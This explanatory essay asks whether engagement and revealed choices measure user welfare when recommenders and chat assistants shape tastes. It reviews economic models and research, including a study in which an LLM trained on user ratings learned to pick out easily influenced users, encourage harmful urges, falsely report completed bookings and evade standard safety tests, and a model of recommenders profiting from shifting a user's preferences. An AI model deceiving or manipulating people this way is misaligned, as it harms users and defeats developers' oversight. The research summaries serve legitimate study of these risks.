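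The records match because Ben's later scores are 6 lower than Asha's, both with the assistant and without it. Someone deciding whether to use it tonight compares two scores under the same tastes, and subtracting 6 from both doesn't change the difference. More generally, let W(c, s) be the welfare that a person with tastes s gets from choice c. Adding any number k(s) that depends only on their tastes to W(c, s) changes how well off they are, but not what they choose while they have those tastes.

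Allowing for some randomness in their behaviour does not help us distinguish Asha from Ben. Suppose we model the chance that each opens the assistant on a given evening with the formula developers use for raters' choices between two answers, replacing reward scores with welfare. Both would then open it on about 73% of evenings in the first month and 98% afterwards, so any sequence of evenings is exactly as likely to come from Asha as from Ben.

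The £20 measures how much each of them would now lose by going a week without the assistant. For Asha, it is also a fair measure of what the assistant has done for her, because her life without it is no worse than it was before she started using it. But Ben asks for £20 because getting used to the assistant has made his evenings without it much worse.

This invented example shows only that a gain and a loss can leave the same record of choices. Real users like Ben might also make choices that set them apart, such as paying for an app that locks them out of the assistant. That purchase would be informative if people like Asha rarely made it.

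### Taking the assistant away

Suppose researchers take the assistant away for a week. Asha's welfare drops from 14 to 10 and Ben's from 8 to 4. Researchers who compared welfare before and during the week would find that removal harmed both equally, by 4 points each.

Suppose the assistant remains unavailable and tastes take a month to return to their original state. From the second month, Asha and Ben both have a welfare of 10, which is 4 points below Asha's level with the assistant but 2 points above Ben's. Ben loses 4 points in the first month and gains 2 in each later month, so he breaks even after three months. A trial that averaged his welfare over the first two months would still show a loss from removal.

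A deactivation trial therefore has to last long enough for tastes to return and measure something other than choice. If researchers offered the assistant back after the long break, both users would again gain 1 point by starting. Both would accept if they thought no further than the next evening, and both would now ask only £5 to go without it for a week. Asha's willingness to accept falls by as much as Ben's, so a fall after a long break isn't a sign of dependence. Researchers could tell the two users apart only by measuring the users' mood or some other aspect of their lives.

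### Why adaptive preferences do not exclude Ben

Ben and Asha both fit von Weizsäcker's definition of adaptive preferences. Both prefer life with the assistant while they are used to life without it (11 against 10), and both still prefer it once they are used to having it (8 against 4 for Ben, 14 against 10 for Asha). The definition refers only to rankings, and they rank the options identically.

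The short proof about improving sequences relies on the cardinal condition that getting used to something never lowers its value. Asha's values meet this condition, but Ben's do not. The assistant is worth 11 to Asha when it is new and 14 once she is used to it, so 10 < 11 ≤ 14 and the proof holds. For Ben, its value falls from 11 to 8 as he gets used to it, so the proof fails at the last step, which would require 11 ≤ 8.

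The theorem that adaptive preferences rule out circles, given some further conditions, does not rule out Ben's losses, because his choices can make him steadily worse off without forming a circle. Suppose the company keeps offering him new versions of the assistant. Each raises his welfare by 1 point in the first month, but once he is used to it he is 2 points worse off than before he switched. He accepts every upgrade, and his settled welfare falls from 10 to 8 to 6 and so on. He prefers each version to the one before by the tastes he has at the time, and he never wants to go back. The fixed ranking V, which is built from improving sequences, therefore rises as his welfare falls.

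The short proof even works for Ben with Asha's scores, since they fit all his choices between having the assistant and going without it. The proof would correctly show that those choices contain no circle, but the scores would not measure his welfare.

### Rational addiction

Economists have a well-known model of habits like Ben's. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, describe a person whose well-being depends on what they consume now and on a stock, S, left behind by what they consumed in the past. Current consumption c adds to the stock, which fades at a rate δ:

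dS/dt = c − δS

The person plans ahead to maximize their total lifetime well-being, discounting the future at a rate σ. A good is addictive if consuming more of it now leads the person to consume more later, which psychologists call reinforcement. It is harmful if a larger stock of past consumption lowers their well-being or earnings, and beneficial if it raises them. Harmful addictions also involve tolerance, meaning the same amount satisfies people less when they have consumed more in the past. Becker and Murphy count jogging and religion among the beneficial addictions.

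In the simplest version of the model, a good is addictive when

(σ + 2δ) F_cS > −F_SS

Here F is the person's well-being at a given moment, including the effect of the stock on their earnings. F_cS is how much a larger stock raises the benefit of consuming a little more, and F_SS is how the effect of the stock changes as the stock grows. The effect of the stock on well-being itself, F_S, does not appear, although its sign determines whether an addiction is harmful or beneficial. Becker and Murphy note that their definition of addiction applies to both kinds. Similarly, past use raises the benefit of another evening with the assistant from 1 to 4 for both Asha and Ben, but it raises her welfare with the assistant by 3 points and lowers his by 3.

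A defender of the model can also reply to the example that people who plan ahead consider future harm before taking up a harmful good, so those who start must expect to gain overall. If Ben could see the table in advance, he would weigh 1 extra point in the first month against 2 fewer points in every later month. Suppose he gives each month w times the weight of the month before. The later losses add up to 2w/(1 − w), which is less than 1 only if w is below one third. Very few people care that little about next month, so a well-informed Ben would almost certainly refuse.

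If he had become used to the assistant by accident and then gave it up, he would lose 4 points in the first month and gain 2 points in each later month. Quitting would be worth it if w is above two thirds. Becker and Murphy also describe quitting as accepting a large short-term loss for a larger long-term gain. If w is between one third and two thirds, he would refuse to start using the assistant but would continue once he was used to it.

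This reply has some merit, because starting can be informative even when continuing is not. Suppose that people like Asha and people like Ben are equally common, and that half of the Bens foresee what will happen and stay away. Two thirds of those who start will then be Ashas. An analyst who knew this could put the odds of a gain at two to one for someone who starts, but later records of use would not change those odds.

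But the reply holds only if people know how a product will change them. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person fell by 34% in the eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. They take this as evidence that smokers look ahead. The fall does suggest that many people respond to news of distant harm, but it also suggests that people who started smoking before the news had not taken that harm into account. Users of a new kind of chat assistant are in a similar position, because nobody has yet used one for decades.

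People's plans are a guide to their welfare only if they also give the future enough weight. Someone who discounts the future steeply and starts a habit expects to gain only because they give the bad months ahead almost no weight. Becker and Murphy rely on what they call a "weak concept of rationality", which allows people to discount the future as steeply as they like. Even a person who ignores the future altogether counts as rational, although Becker and Murphy ask whether such a person deserves the name. In *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, Chaloupka (1990) found that younger and less educated smokers behaved much more short-sightedly than older and more educated ones.

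The reply also assumes that people stick to their plans. In *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) study people who give extra weight to whatever is immediate each time they choose. Such people tend to consume too much of an addictive product. Knowing about this weakness can lead them to consume less, but it can also lead them to consume more, because someone who expects to give in tomorrow anyway may see little point in holding out tonight.

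It is hard to tell from purchase data whether people who look ahead also keep to their plans. Becker and Murphy's model predicts that people will cut down on an addictive good as soon as they learn that its price will rise. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* tests this on American cigarette taxes that states had passed but not yet brought into force, and finds that consumption did fall. The paper then sets out a second model, in which smokers also respond to future prices but do not keep to their plans. The fall in consumption therefore fits both models, though they differ on whether smokers are choosing well. In Becker and Murphy's model, a government should tax cigarettes only for the harm smokers do to others, while in the second it should also take account of the harm they do to themselves.

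Evidence on well-being can help when purchases don't show whether people are better off. *Anti-Smoking Policies and Smoker Well-Being* (2016) examines British tobacco taxes and smokers' well-being. According to Frontier Economics' *New research finds evidence that tobacco tax increases can improve smokers’ well-being*, the results suggest that tax rises made smokers better off, perhaps by helping them smoke less, as they had wanted to. If smokers were already following the best plan available to them, this would be surprising, because a higher price would only leave them with less to spend.

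Critics of the rational model have also objected that many addicts are miserable. Becker and Murphy answer that people often become addicted because something else, such as a divorce, has made them unhappy, and that they would be unhappier still without the drug. The first point is a useful caution, because a fall from 10 to 8 does not by itself show that the assistant caused it. The second is true of Ben only in his first month without the assistant.

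### What purchases can reveal about a change of taste

An economist might hope to learn more from a longer record that included changes in prices. Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, worked out how much such a record can reveal if a person's taste for just one good is allowed to change. They write the person's utility in period t as

u(q; α_t) = v(q) + α_t q₁

where q is the basket the person buys, v is a base utility that never changes, q₁ is the amount of the chosen good, and α_t is the taste for that good in period t. They prove that this formula can fit any finite record of prices and purchases whatsoever, provided that the amount of the chosen good is different in every period. If the amount repeats, as it would for someone who bought none for several years, the formula still fits as long as the other purchases in those years contain no loop of the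 kind that fails Afriat's test.

The proof works because losing some of one's taste for a good has the same effect on purchases as a rise in its price. The shopper in the earlier example failed Afriat's test by switching from four coffees and one tea to one coffee and four teas when the prices swapped. Suppose the shopper had lost some of their taste for coffee by the second week, and was buying as if it cost £3 instead of £1. With tea at £2, the second basket then costs £11 and the first £14, so turning down the first no longer contradicts the previous week's choice. The receipts fit equally well if the shopper's taste for coffee never changed and they came to like tea more.

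Once economists allow this much, hardly any record can contradict the theory. They can still test whether fixed tastes could explain the purchases and, if not, find the smallest change in tastes that could. Adams and colleagues did this for tobacco in the United Kingdom, where its price rose considerably relative to other everyday goods between 1980 and 2000. They used a household spending survey to follow the cohort aged 25 to 35 in 1980, grouped by education and by the share of their budget spent on tobacco. The survey covered different households each year, so the comparison assumes that people within each education group stayed in the same order from lightest to heaviest smoker.

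The higher price alone could not explain the fall in smoking in any group. Among light and moderate smokers, those with more education had moved further away from tobacco, but among heavy smokers the difference was not statistically significant. In an earlier version of the work, *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, Adams (2013) adds that these results concern what people would pay for tobacco, which also depends on their income. Without further assumptions, the difference between education groups was no longer statistically significant once she separated out the underlying taste for tobacco.

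The study gives good reason to think that something other than price changed people's willingness to pay for tobacco. It does not try to establish whether the change made them better off, and the formula should not be used for that. For Asha and Ben, with v fixed at 10 and a taste for the assistant that rises from 1 to 4, the formula gives 11 and then 14 with the assistant, and 10 without it throughout. These are Asha's scores, but they fit Ben's choices just as well. An economist who read them as welfare would conclude that every user who had grown attached to the assistant had gained from it. Adams and colleagues note that the size of a taste change has no meaning until one chooses a scale for v.

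### Whether welfare can be compared across tastes

All of this assumes that Ben's 10 and his later 8 are on the same scale, and von Weizsäcker rejects such comparisons. On his view, in January Ben prefers having the assistant, in December he still does, and there is no further fact about whether he has lost 2 points.

If that is right, nobody can say that Ben has lost or that Asha has gained. A company that cites a year of daily use as evidence that its users are better off than before they joined makes the same kind of comparison as its critics. Without that comparison, the company could claim only that its users would now rather keep the assistant than lose it.

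The objection mainly troubles desire theorists, since a hedonist can still compare how pleasant Ben's evenings were before and after, and an objective list theorist can ask what has happened to his friendships. But even a desire theorist can describe the difference between Asha and Ben without a common scale. Suppose someone tells each of them in January exactly how the year with the assistant would go, and asks whether they would rather have that year or a year without the assistant. They only have to rank the two years, not put a number on either. As Vanberg pointed out, von Weizsäcker's own Improvement Axiom relies on preferences of this kind. Asha would probably choose the year with the assistant. Ben might well refuse it, contrary to the axiom, though nothing in his daily use would show this. If he went ahead anyway, he might give a different answer in December, and the desire theorist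 would then have to decide which answer should count.

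## What changes when the system that reads tastes also shapes them

In the examples so far, people's tastes changed because they got used to something, and nobody was steering the change. A feed recommender picks videos using its estimate of a user's tastes. If watching those videos changes what the user likes, the recommender helps produce the tastes it estimates.

### Two conditions of the economic theory

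In the 2005 version of his theory, von Weizsäcker describes a person's tastes by a list of numbers, q, which depends on the basket x that the person consumes:

dq/dt = Qx − αq

Here Qx is what current consumption adds to tastes, and α is the rate at which the effect of older consumption fades. If someone keeps consuming the same basket, q settles at Qx/α, whatever its starting value. In this equation, only the person's own consumption changes their tastes, though von Weizsäcker argues that similar results hold when people come to like what their neighbours buy.

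A feed arguably meets this condition, because a user's tastes still depend on what the user watches, but it changes how x is chosen. In the theory, people choose x from everything they can afford, at prices that do not depend on their tastes. On a feed, they choose from a few items that the recommender has selected using its estimate of q. A chat assistant departs further from the equation because it can argue for or against a taste directly. If Maya asks an assistant whether to go back to her choir, the answer may change what she wants before she has consumed anything different.

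Whoever selects the options also decides which improving sequences can happen. The person used to mild curry reached the hottest dish only because the menu included the strengths in between. A system that offered television, gaming and reading in the right order could lead the person in the three-basket example round the loop indefinitely, and every move would feel like an improvement.

The theory's other condition is that someone's settled purchases must not depend on the tastes they started with. In the 2013 draft, von Weizsäcker considers what happens when this condition fails. A person may then have two resting points on the same budget, A and B, with B ranking higher on V. Someone at A stays there because every small change they can afford looks worse, and the sequence of improvements that leads to B begins with baskets they cannot afford. People who start on one side of a "watershed"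 between the two points drift to A, and people who start on the other side drift to B.

Suppose Maya could settle into evenings of mostly singing or evenings of mostly videos, that singing ranks higher under V, and that the watershed is an hour of videos a night. If she watches for fifty minutes, she will gradually return to singing. If a run of well-chosen clips keeps her watching for seventy, she will drift towards evenings of mostly videos and stay there without the feed doing anything special. Her viewing would look as settled as that of someone who formed the same habit unaided.

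Von Weizsäcker raises this possibility for advertising, where a supplier could profit by pushing a customer across the watershed to the worse resting point. He does not object to persuasion as such, because he sees no reason to treat the tastes people had before an advertisement as their true ones. He would ask whether the advertising keeps people at an inferior resting point when they would otherwise have reached a better one. He thinks this is unlikely for harmless products but possible for cigarettes. An advertiser usually sends the same message to many people, whereas a recommender can estimate which side of the watershed each user is on.

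### A model in which the system can change the reward

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model a system that can change its user's tastes. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard description of a system that acts repeatedly. At each step the system is in a state s, takes an action a, moves to a new state with some probability, and receives a reward R. It aims for the largest total reward over a set number of steps, called the horizon. In this standard process, the rule that assigns rewards never changes.

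In their dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), the reward R_θ depends on the user's "cognitive state" θ. This covers anything that affects how the user judges the system's actions, including tastes, beliefs and moods. An action can change θ as well as s, so the same action may earn a different reward tomorrow, and someone has to decide which θ should score each step. Carroll and colleagues argue that developers who train a recommender to maximise engagement over time have in effect already decided. Each click reflects the user's state at that moment, so the recommender maximises

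R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R_θ₂(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

In their main example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. With his original tastes, Bob gives a day without conspiracy theories a score of 10 and a day with them −100. A single day of them turns him into a believer, who scores further days with them at 100 and days without them at −100. If the recommender then does nothing for a day, he goes back to his original tastes. The totals are:

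| Horizon | Do nothing every day | Show conspiracy theories every day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | −100 |
| 2 days | 20 | 0 |
| 3 days | 30 | 100 |
| 10 days | 100 | 800 |

The conspiracy theories score 110 points lower than doing nothing on the first day and 90 points higher on each later day, so their total is higher from the third day on. Judged by Bob's original tastes, ten days of them would score −1,000. Becker and Murphy's rational addict also weighs an early loss against later gains that come from having changed, but here the recommender does the planning, to maximise Bob's engagement.

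Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for cases with two sets of tastes and an irreversible change. If the system can get more reward per step on average after the change than it could without it, then over a long enough horizon its best policy is to cause the change. Changing someone's tastes therefore increases the system's reward in the long run if the new tastes are easier to satisfy with what the system has to offer.

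The same numbers can describe influence that many people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues replace Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch, and the recommender with an AI personal trainer. She dislikes the first nudge to exercise but is glad of later ones. One might want the trainer to influence Diana but not want the recommender to influence Bob, yet the two problems are mathematically identical. They compare eight standards for deciding whose tastes should count, and a later section discusses that choice.

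### Incentives and side effects

A system can also change tastes without gaining anything from the change. Suppose Maya's feed maximises only tonight's viewing and shows her comedy clips because she will watch them longest. Months of clips may weaken her interest in singing, but the feed would have picked the same clips if her tastes could not change, so the change is a side effect. Bob's recommender, by contrast, shows him conspiracy theories only because they change his tastes, and would do nothing if his tastes were fixed, so it has an incentive to influence him.

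Carroll and colleagues define these terms more broadly. On their definition, a policy influences a user if the user's cognitive state develops differently than it would if the system did nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences the user. Maya's feed could therefore count as having an incentive if clips are the only way to get the most viewing tonight. The narrower distinction is more useful for predicting how tastes will change, because an incentive pushes them towards whatever is easiest to satisfy, while a side effect can push them in any direction.

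A company could try to remove the incentive by optimizing its recommender only for the next click, but according to Carroll and colleagues, this helps with some kinds of influence and makes others worse. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps or is rewarded late, as in Bob's case. But it also leaves out long-term costs. Clickbait raises engagement right away but makes users trust later recommendations less, so a recommender optimized only for the next click will keep choosing it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

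They also warn that it can be hard to tell whether a system has a short horizon. X's published model predicts how a user will react to each post, which suggests a short horizon. But if a company tries two versions of a feed for a month and keeps the one that more users return to, it is selecting for results over a month, even if each version optimizes only for the next click. A version that happened to make its users' tastes easier to satisfy would have an advantage.

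A system can also have an incentive to influence people without manipulating them. Franklin and colleagues cite the view that influence is manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. By that standard, Diana's trainer might not be manipulating her if it gave her reasons, even though it profits from changing her mind.

### The 2022 simulations

Two years before the DR-MDP paper, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used simulated users to test whether recommenders would act on such an incentive (*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, 2022). They represented each user's tastes as a direction on a circle. Users mostly picked items close to their tastes, with some randomness. Their tastes also shifted gradually towards ones they expected to be easier to satisfy, given what the recommender had been showing them. The researchers adapted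 this rule from work by Bernheim and colleagues. Users whose tastes lay in certain directions chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to plan ahead. They then scored the items users chose against three sets of tastes: those the users had at the time, those they had started with, and those they would have developed with a feed of random items, which stood in for having no recommender. A third recommender planned ahead but was also rewarded during training for items that scored well against the last two sets.

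| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with credit for the other tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by about 31%, but users ended up with items that had no value by their starting tastes. The recommender that maximised immediate engagement moved tastes in the same direction, though much less. The third recommender did far better by the other two standards, but it got about 30% less engagement than the one that simply planned ahead, a loss that would matter to a company that depends on engagement.

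The simulations show that an incentive can lead an ordinary training method to shift tastes. They are weak evidence about how often this happens, because the researchers chose a setting in which a recommender that plans ahead would act on the incentive, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. Scoring the same items by three sets of tastes also requires a common scale, which von Weizsäcker would reject.

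In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice. The DR-MDP paper developed the theory and left tests with real human data to future work. Some of the same researchers meanwhile began studying chat assistants.

### Training an assistant on its users' ratings

Developers can train an assistant directly on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost them nothing to collect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what this could lead to. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, open, already safety-trained model, talk to simulated users. Other language models played these users and rated its replies. The researchers trained Llama towards highly rated replies and away from low-rated ones, then repeated the cycle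 with new conversations.

The researchers chose situations in which a bad reply could earn a good rating. In one, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked replies that encouraged it. In another, users asked for a ticket and could not see that the booking had failed. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging the urges and falsely telling users that it had booked their tickets.

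Not all real users would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the users in this setting easy to influence and gave the model some background about each user. Even when only 2% were easy to influence, the model learned to recognise them from the background and encouraged their harmful urges, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This also happened when the background did not describe them as gullible. The model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no different from before, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the change.

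The researchers' fixes worked only in part. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about the ticket and unexpectedly began to talk users out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

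Little of this involves a change of taste. The conversations about harmful urges lasted one reply, and the users wanted encouragement from the start. The customer with no ticket gives a good rating because of a false belief. The setting closest to Bob's case has users who are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, because simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, which should give more room for slow influence, but training became unstable and the harm did not increase much.

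So the experiment is mainly evidence that training on ratings can teach an assistant to treat people differently depending on how easily it can win their approval. Williams and colleagues also saw harmful behaviour increase in the Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. All the models tested are small by today's standards, and the users were simulated.

Studies with real people have tested parts of this mechanism. Williams and colleagues cite concurrent work by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people checking their answers. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) summarises two more recent experiments. Sabour and colleagues gave advisers built on GPT-4o a hidden objective, and the odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold. At those odds, someone who would otherwise choose it 20% of the time would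 choose it 56% to 67% of the time. Participants still rated the advisers as helpful. The researchers supplied these advisers' objective, whereas Williams and colleagues' model learned its behaviour from ratings.

The other experiment, by Akbulut and colleagues, had 10,101 participants and found that how often a model tries to manipulate people does not reliably predict how well it succeeds. This matters for the simulations because another language model decided whether the manipulation had worked. A model trained that way might be more or less persuasive with real people than the simulations suggest.

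### What happened when users of X switched feeds

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on real feed users. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid active American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either its algorithmic or its chronological feed, assigned at random. The algorithmic feed is X's recommender and includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, while the chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished the study had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for them and off for everyone else.

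Switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, these users became 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Their party loyalties and wellbeing did not measurably change. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of the political opinions, even though that part of the study had three times as many people.

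Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow them. Those accounts stay in a user's feed after the user turns the algorithm off. In the posts that users would have seen on the chronological feed at the end of the study, the share from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for users who had switched the algorithm on than for those who had never left the chronological feed.

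Nobody in the study switched the algorithm on and then off again, so it can't establish that switching back fails to undo the effects. The people who switched it off were already using it, and they may differ from people who had chosen to avoid it. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for differences such as age and education, and the contrast between switching on and switching off remained. They accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could still account for some of it. There is better evidence that people kept following accounts they had followed while using the algorithm, and this is enough to make their present feed depend on which feed they used in the past.

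Evidence from other platforms is weaker. In a large study during the 2020 American election, researchers moved Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. If the results from X are a guide, switching the algorithm off would have little effect even if it had changed people's attitudes when they first started using it. Gauthier and colleagues also cite studies of YouTube's recommendations that found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see increasingly polarised content. This is reassuring about extremism, but it does not settle whether tastes change, since Maya could go from singing to comedy without ever seeing a polarising video.

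### Changed tastes and changed beliefs

Suppose a user starts asking for jazz after a month on a music feed. The feed may have given them a taste for it, or it may have introduced them to music that already suited their tastes. Their requests would be the same in both cases, but only a new taste changes the standard used to measure their welfare. If the user has only learned what is available, their tastes still provide a fixed standard, and their later choices are better informed than their earlier ones.

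A feed can also give people false beliefs. Someone who sees mostly angry posts may conclude that the platform has nothing else, and choose accordingly. Bernheim's method can handle mistakes of this kind, such as Norma's choice of the wrong box.

Carroll and colleagues point out that current methods for learning what people want do not separate their wants from their beliefs. They find it strange to call a change in beliefs alone a change in the reward function, but they keep both in θ because nobody has a reliable way to separate them. They add that developers who modeled beliefs separately would have to score actions by what the user would think of them with correct beliefs. Otherwise a system could raise its score by deceiving people, as the booking assistant did.

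In the 2022 simulations, a change in users' beliefs causes the change in their tastes. The simulated users form expectations about what the recommender will show them, then move towards tastes those items would satisfy. If real people do the same, telling them early what else is available might prevent part of the shift.

This distinction limits what one can conclude from the experiment on X. A person whose tastes never changed might well follow a conservative activist after discovering the account. In the DR-MDP, the list of followed accounts is part of the state s, not θ, so it can persist even if the user's mind has not changed. The shift in opinions does show that something in people's minds changed, but a lower opinion of Zelensky could come from new beliefs about what he has done, and a higher priority for immigration could come from new beliefs about how many people are arriving. Researchers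 could learn more by giving a comparison group on the chronological feed a list of the accounts the algorithm promotes. If that group followed them just as often, knowing about the accounts would be enough to explain the new follows.

### How well the premise holds for each product

A feed recommender clearly reads its users' tastes, since it uses them to choose what to show. There is indirect evidence that using a feed also changes those tastes. On X, the algorithm changed users' opinions by around a tenth of a standard deviation in seven weeks and had a lasting effect on whom they followed. Many people use a feed for years, and over that time such effects could build up or wear off. The narrower claim that feeds move people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy rests on theory and simulation. It is most plausible for companies that train or select their recommenders for engagement over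 weeks or months.

Chat assistants usually adapt to each user less directly than feeds do, because a thumbs-up usually affects a later version of the model, which then talks to everyone. But Williams and colleagues' results suggest that a single model can learn to treat people differently based on cues in the conversation, and an assistant that remembers earlier conversations has more of these cues. An assistant can also try to change what people want by talking to them about it. Sabour and colleagues' participants chose differently after advice from an assistant, but a worse choice on one occasion doesn't show a lasting change of taste. A trial of relationship-seeking AI, described in the section on satisfaction ratings, comes closer to testing for a lasting change.

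Whether an assistant changes what its users want depends largely on what they use it for. Someone who wants a letter translated had that purpose before the conversation began, and the assistant has little chance to change it. But someone who talks to it every evening for company may come to want that company through the conversations themselves. This kind of influence is most plausible when people use assistants for company, but there is less evidence for it than for the influence of feeds.

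## When engagement tracks benefit and when it does not

Engagement can be a poor guide to welfare even when a product does not change what its users want. People often use products on impulse in ways they would not have chosen in advance and later regret, and a company that measures time spent includes this use in its total. This problem is easier to study than a preference shift because the user's considered view stays the same, so researchers can compare behaviour with it.

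### A user with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl. But the guest may have eaten without thinking, and may be hoping that the host will move the bowl. In the paper's model, the platform wants only to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour, not from pursuing advertising revenue.

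Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the model measures welfare by what the reflective self wants. The user sees one item after another, and four numbers describe the session:

- v̄ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could have done in the time an item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
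- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and gains v̄ − W from each. After that it wants to leave, but it has to wait for an item that fails to hook the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs the user W and gives nothing back. So:

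expected length of a session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value of a session = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v̄ is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5, and the platform gradually makes its content more moreish:

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Value of the session to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user has quit) | 0 |

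The reflective self decides whether to open the app. At a moreishness of 0.9, a visit would be worth −5, so the user stops coming. The platform sees sessions get steadily longer until the visits stop. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that produces the longest sessions is always worth zero to the user.

Now suppose the platform leaves p at 0 and finds content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer, raising q to 0.8. Sessions again last five items, but each session is worth 10 instead of 1. The platform cannot tell from session length alone which of these changes it has made.

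More engagement can also lower welfare under these formulas. Suppose a change adds A items that the user wants and B items that they watch on impulse, and the value of an item stays the same. The session gets longer by A + B, and its value changes by (v̄ − W)A − WB. The user is worse off if WB > (v̄ − W)A, which with the numbers above means more than two added impulse items for every added wanted one.

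Moreish content is not always bad, because it is often more enjoyable too. If v̄ rises with moreishness, as 3 + 2p, the value of a session climbs from 4 to 5 as p goes from 0 to 0.5 and then falls, so engagement is a good guide to welfare only up to that point. Engagement and welfare can also diverge without impulsive behaviour, if the content takes longer to give people what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done.

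The model treats users as static, as its authors acknowledge. It assumes that a user's reflective self wants the same things after a year on the platform as on the first day. Those fixed wants provide a standard for judging the platform, and in principle one could find out whether it meets that standard by asking the user. The assumption doesn't hold for Maya, who lost interest in her choir, because by spring her reflective self also prefers the videos.

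The abrupt quitting also depends on this assumption. Suppose using the app has made the user's other ways of spending an evening less rewarding, as happened to Ben with his assistant, and W has fallen from 1 to 0.5. At a moreishness of 0.9, a visit is now worth 0.5 instead of −5, so the user who would have quit keeps visiting, for sessions of eleven items. A platform could mistake this for an improvement in its content, when only the user's alternatives have changed, by becoming worse.

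### Measuring the use that people would rather avoid

The best evidence on impulsive use comes from a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, reported in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022). The researchers asked participants to install an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They wanted to separate habit from lack of self-control, which people conflate when they call an app addictive. Habit means that using an app today raises the desire to use it tomorrow. Lack of self-control means that people use it more than they would have chosen in advance.

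Their model treats habit much as Becker and Murphy do, as a stock built up by past use, and adds a term for temptation. In the moment, people choose as if each unit of use were worth γ more than it was when they planned ahead.

To measure habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, a 39% reduction. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less, about a fifth of the original effect, over the three weeks after that.

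Participants knew about the payments three weeks in advance, so the planners in Becker and Murphy's model would have started cutting down at once, as they would before a tax rise. Participants predicted quite accurately that their use would stay lower after the payments ended. Yet they cut down in advance by only 12% as much as the model implies for people who take full account of habit, and possibly not at all. So they knew about the habit but mostly ignored it when deciding how much to use. This weakens the argument that people who take up a habit must have weighed its later effects.

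To measure self-control, the researchers let a separate, randomly chosen group set daily time limits, which in most cases they could not override on the spot. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but 78% set limits that constrained them and kept them until the end. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Someone happy with their own use would have little reason to pay to restrict it.

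From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than the 22 minutes because each unplanned minute also increases later use through habit. The estimate depends on assumptions about how demand responds to price and how habits fade, since the experiment did not measure the 31% directly. Participants also volunteered through advertisements at the start of the pandemic and received guidance on setting limits in the surveys. Reweighting the sample to resemble American adults made the estimate larger.

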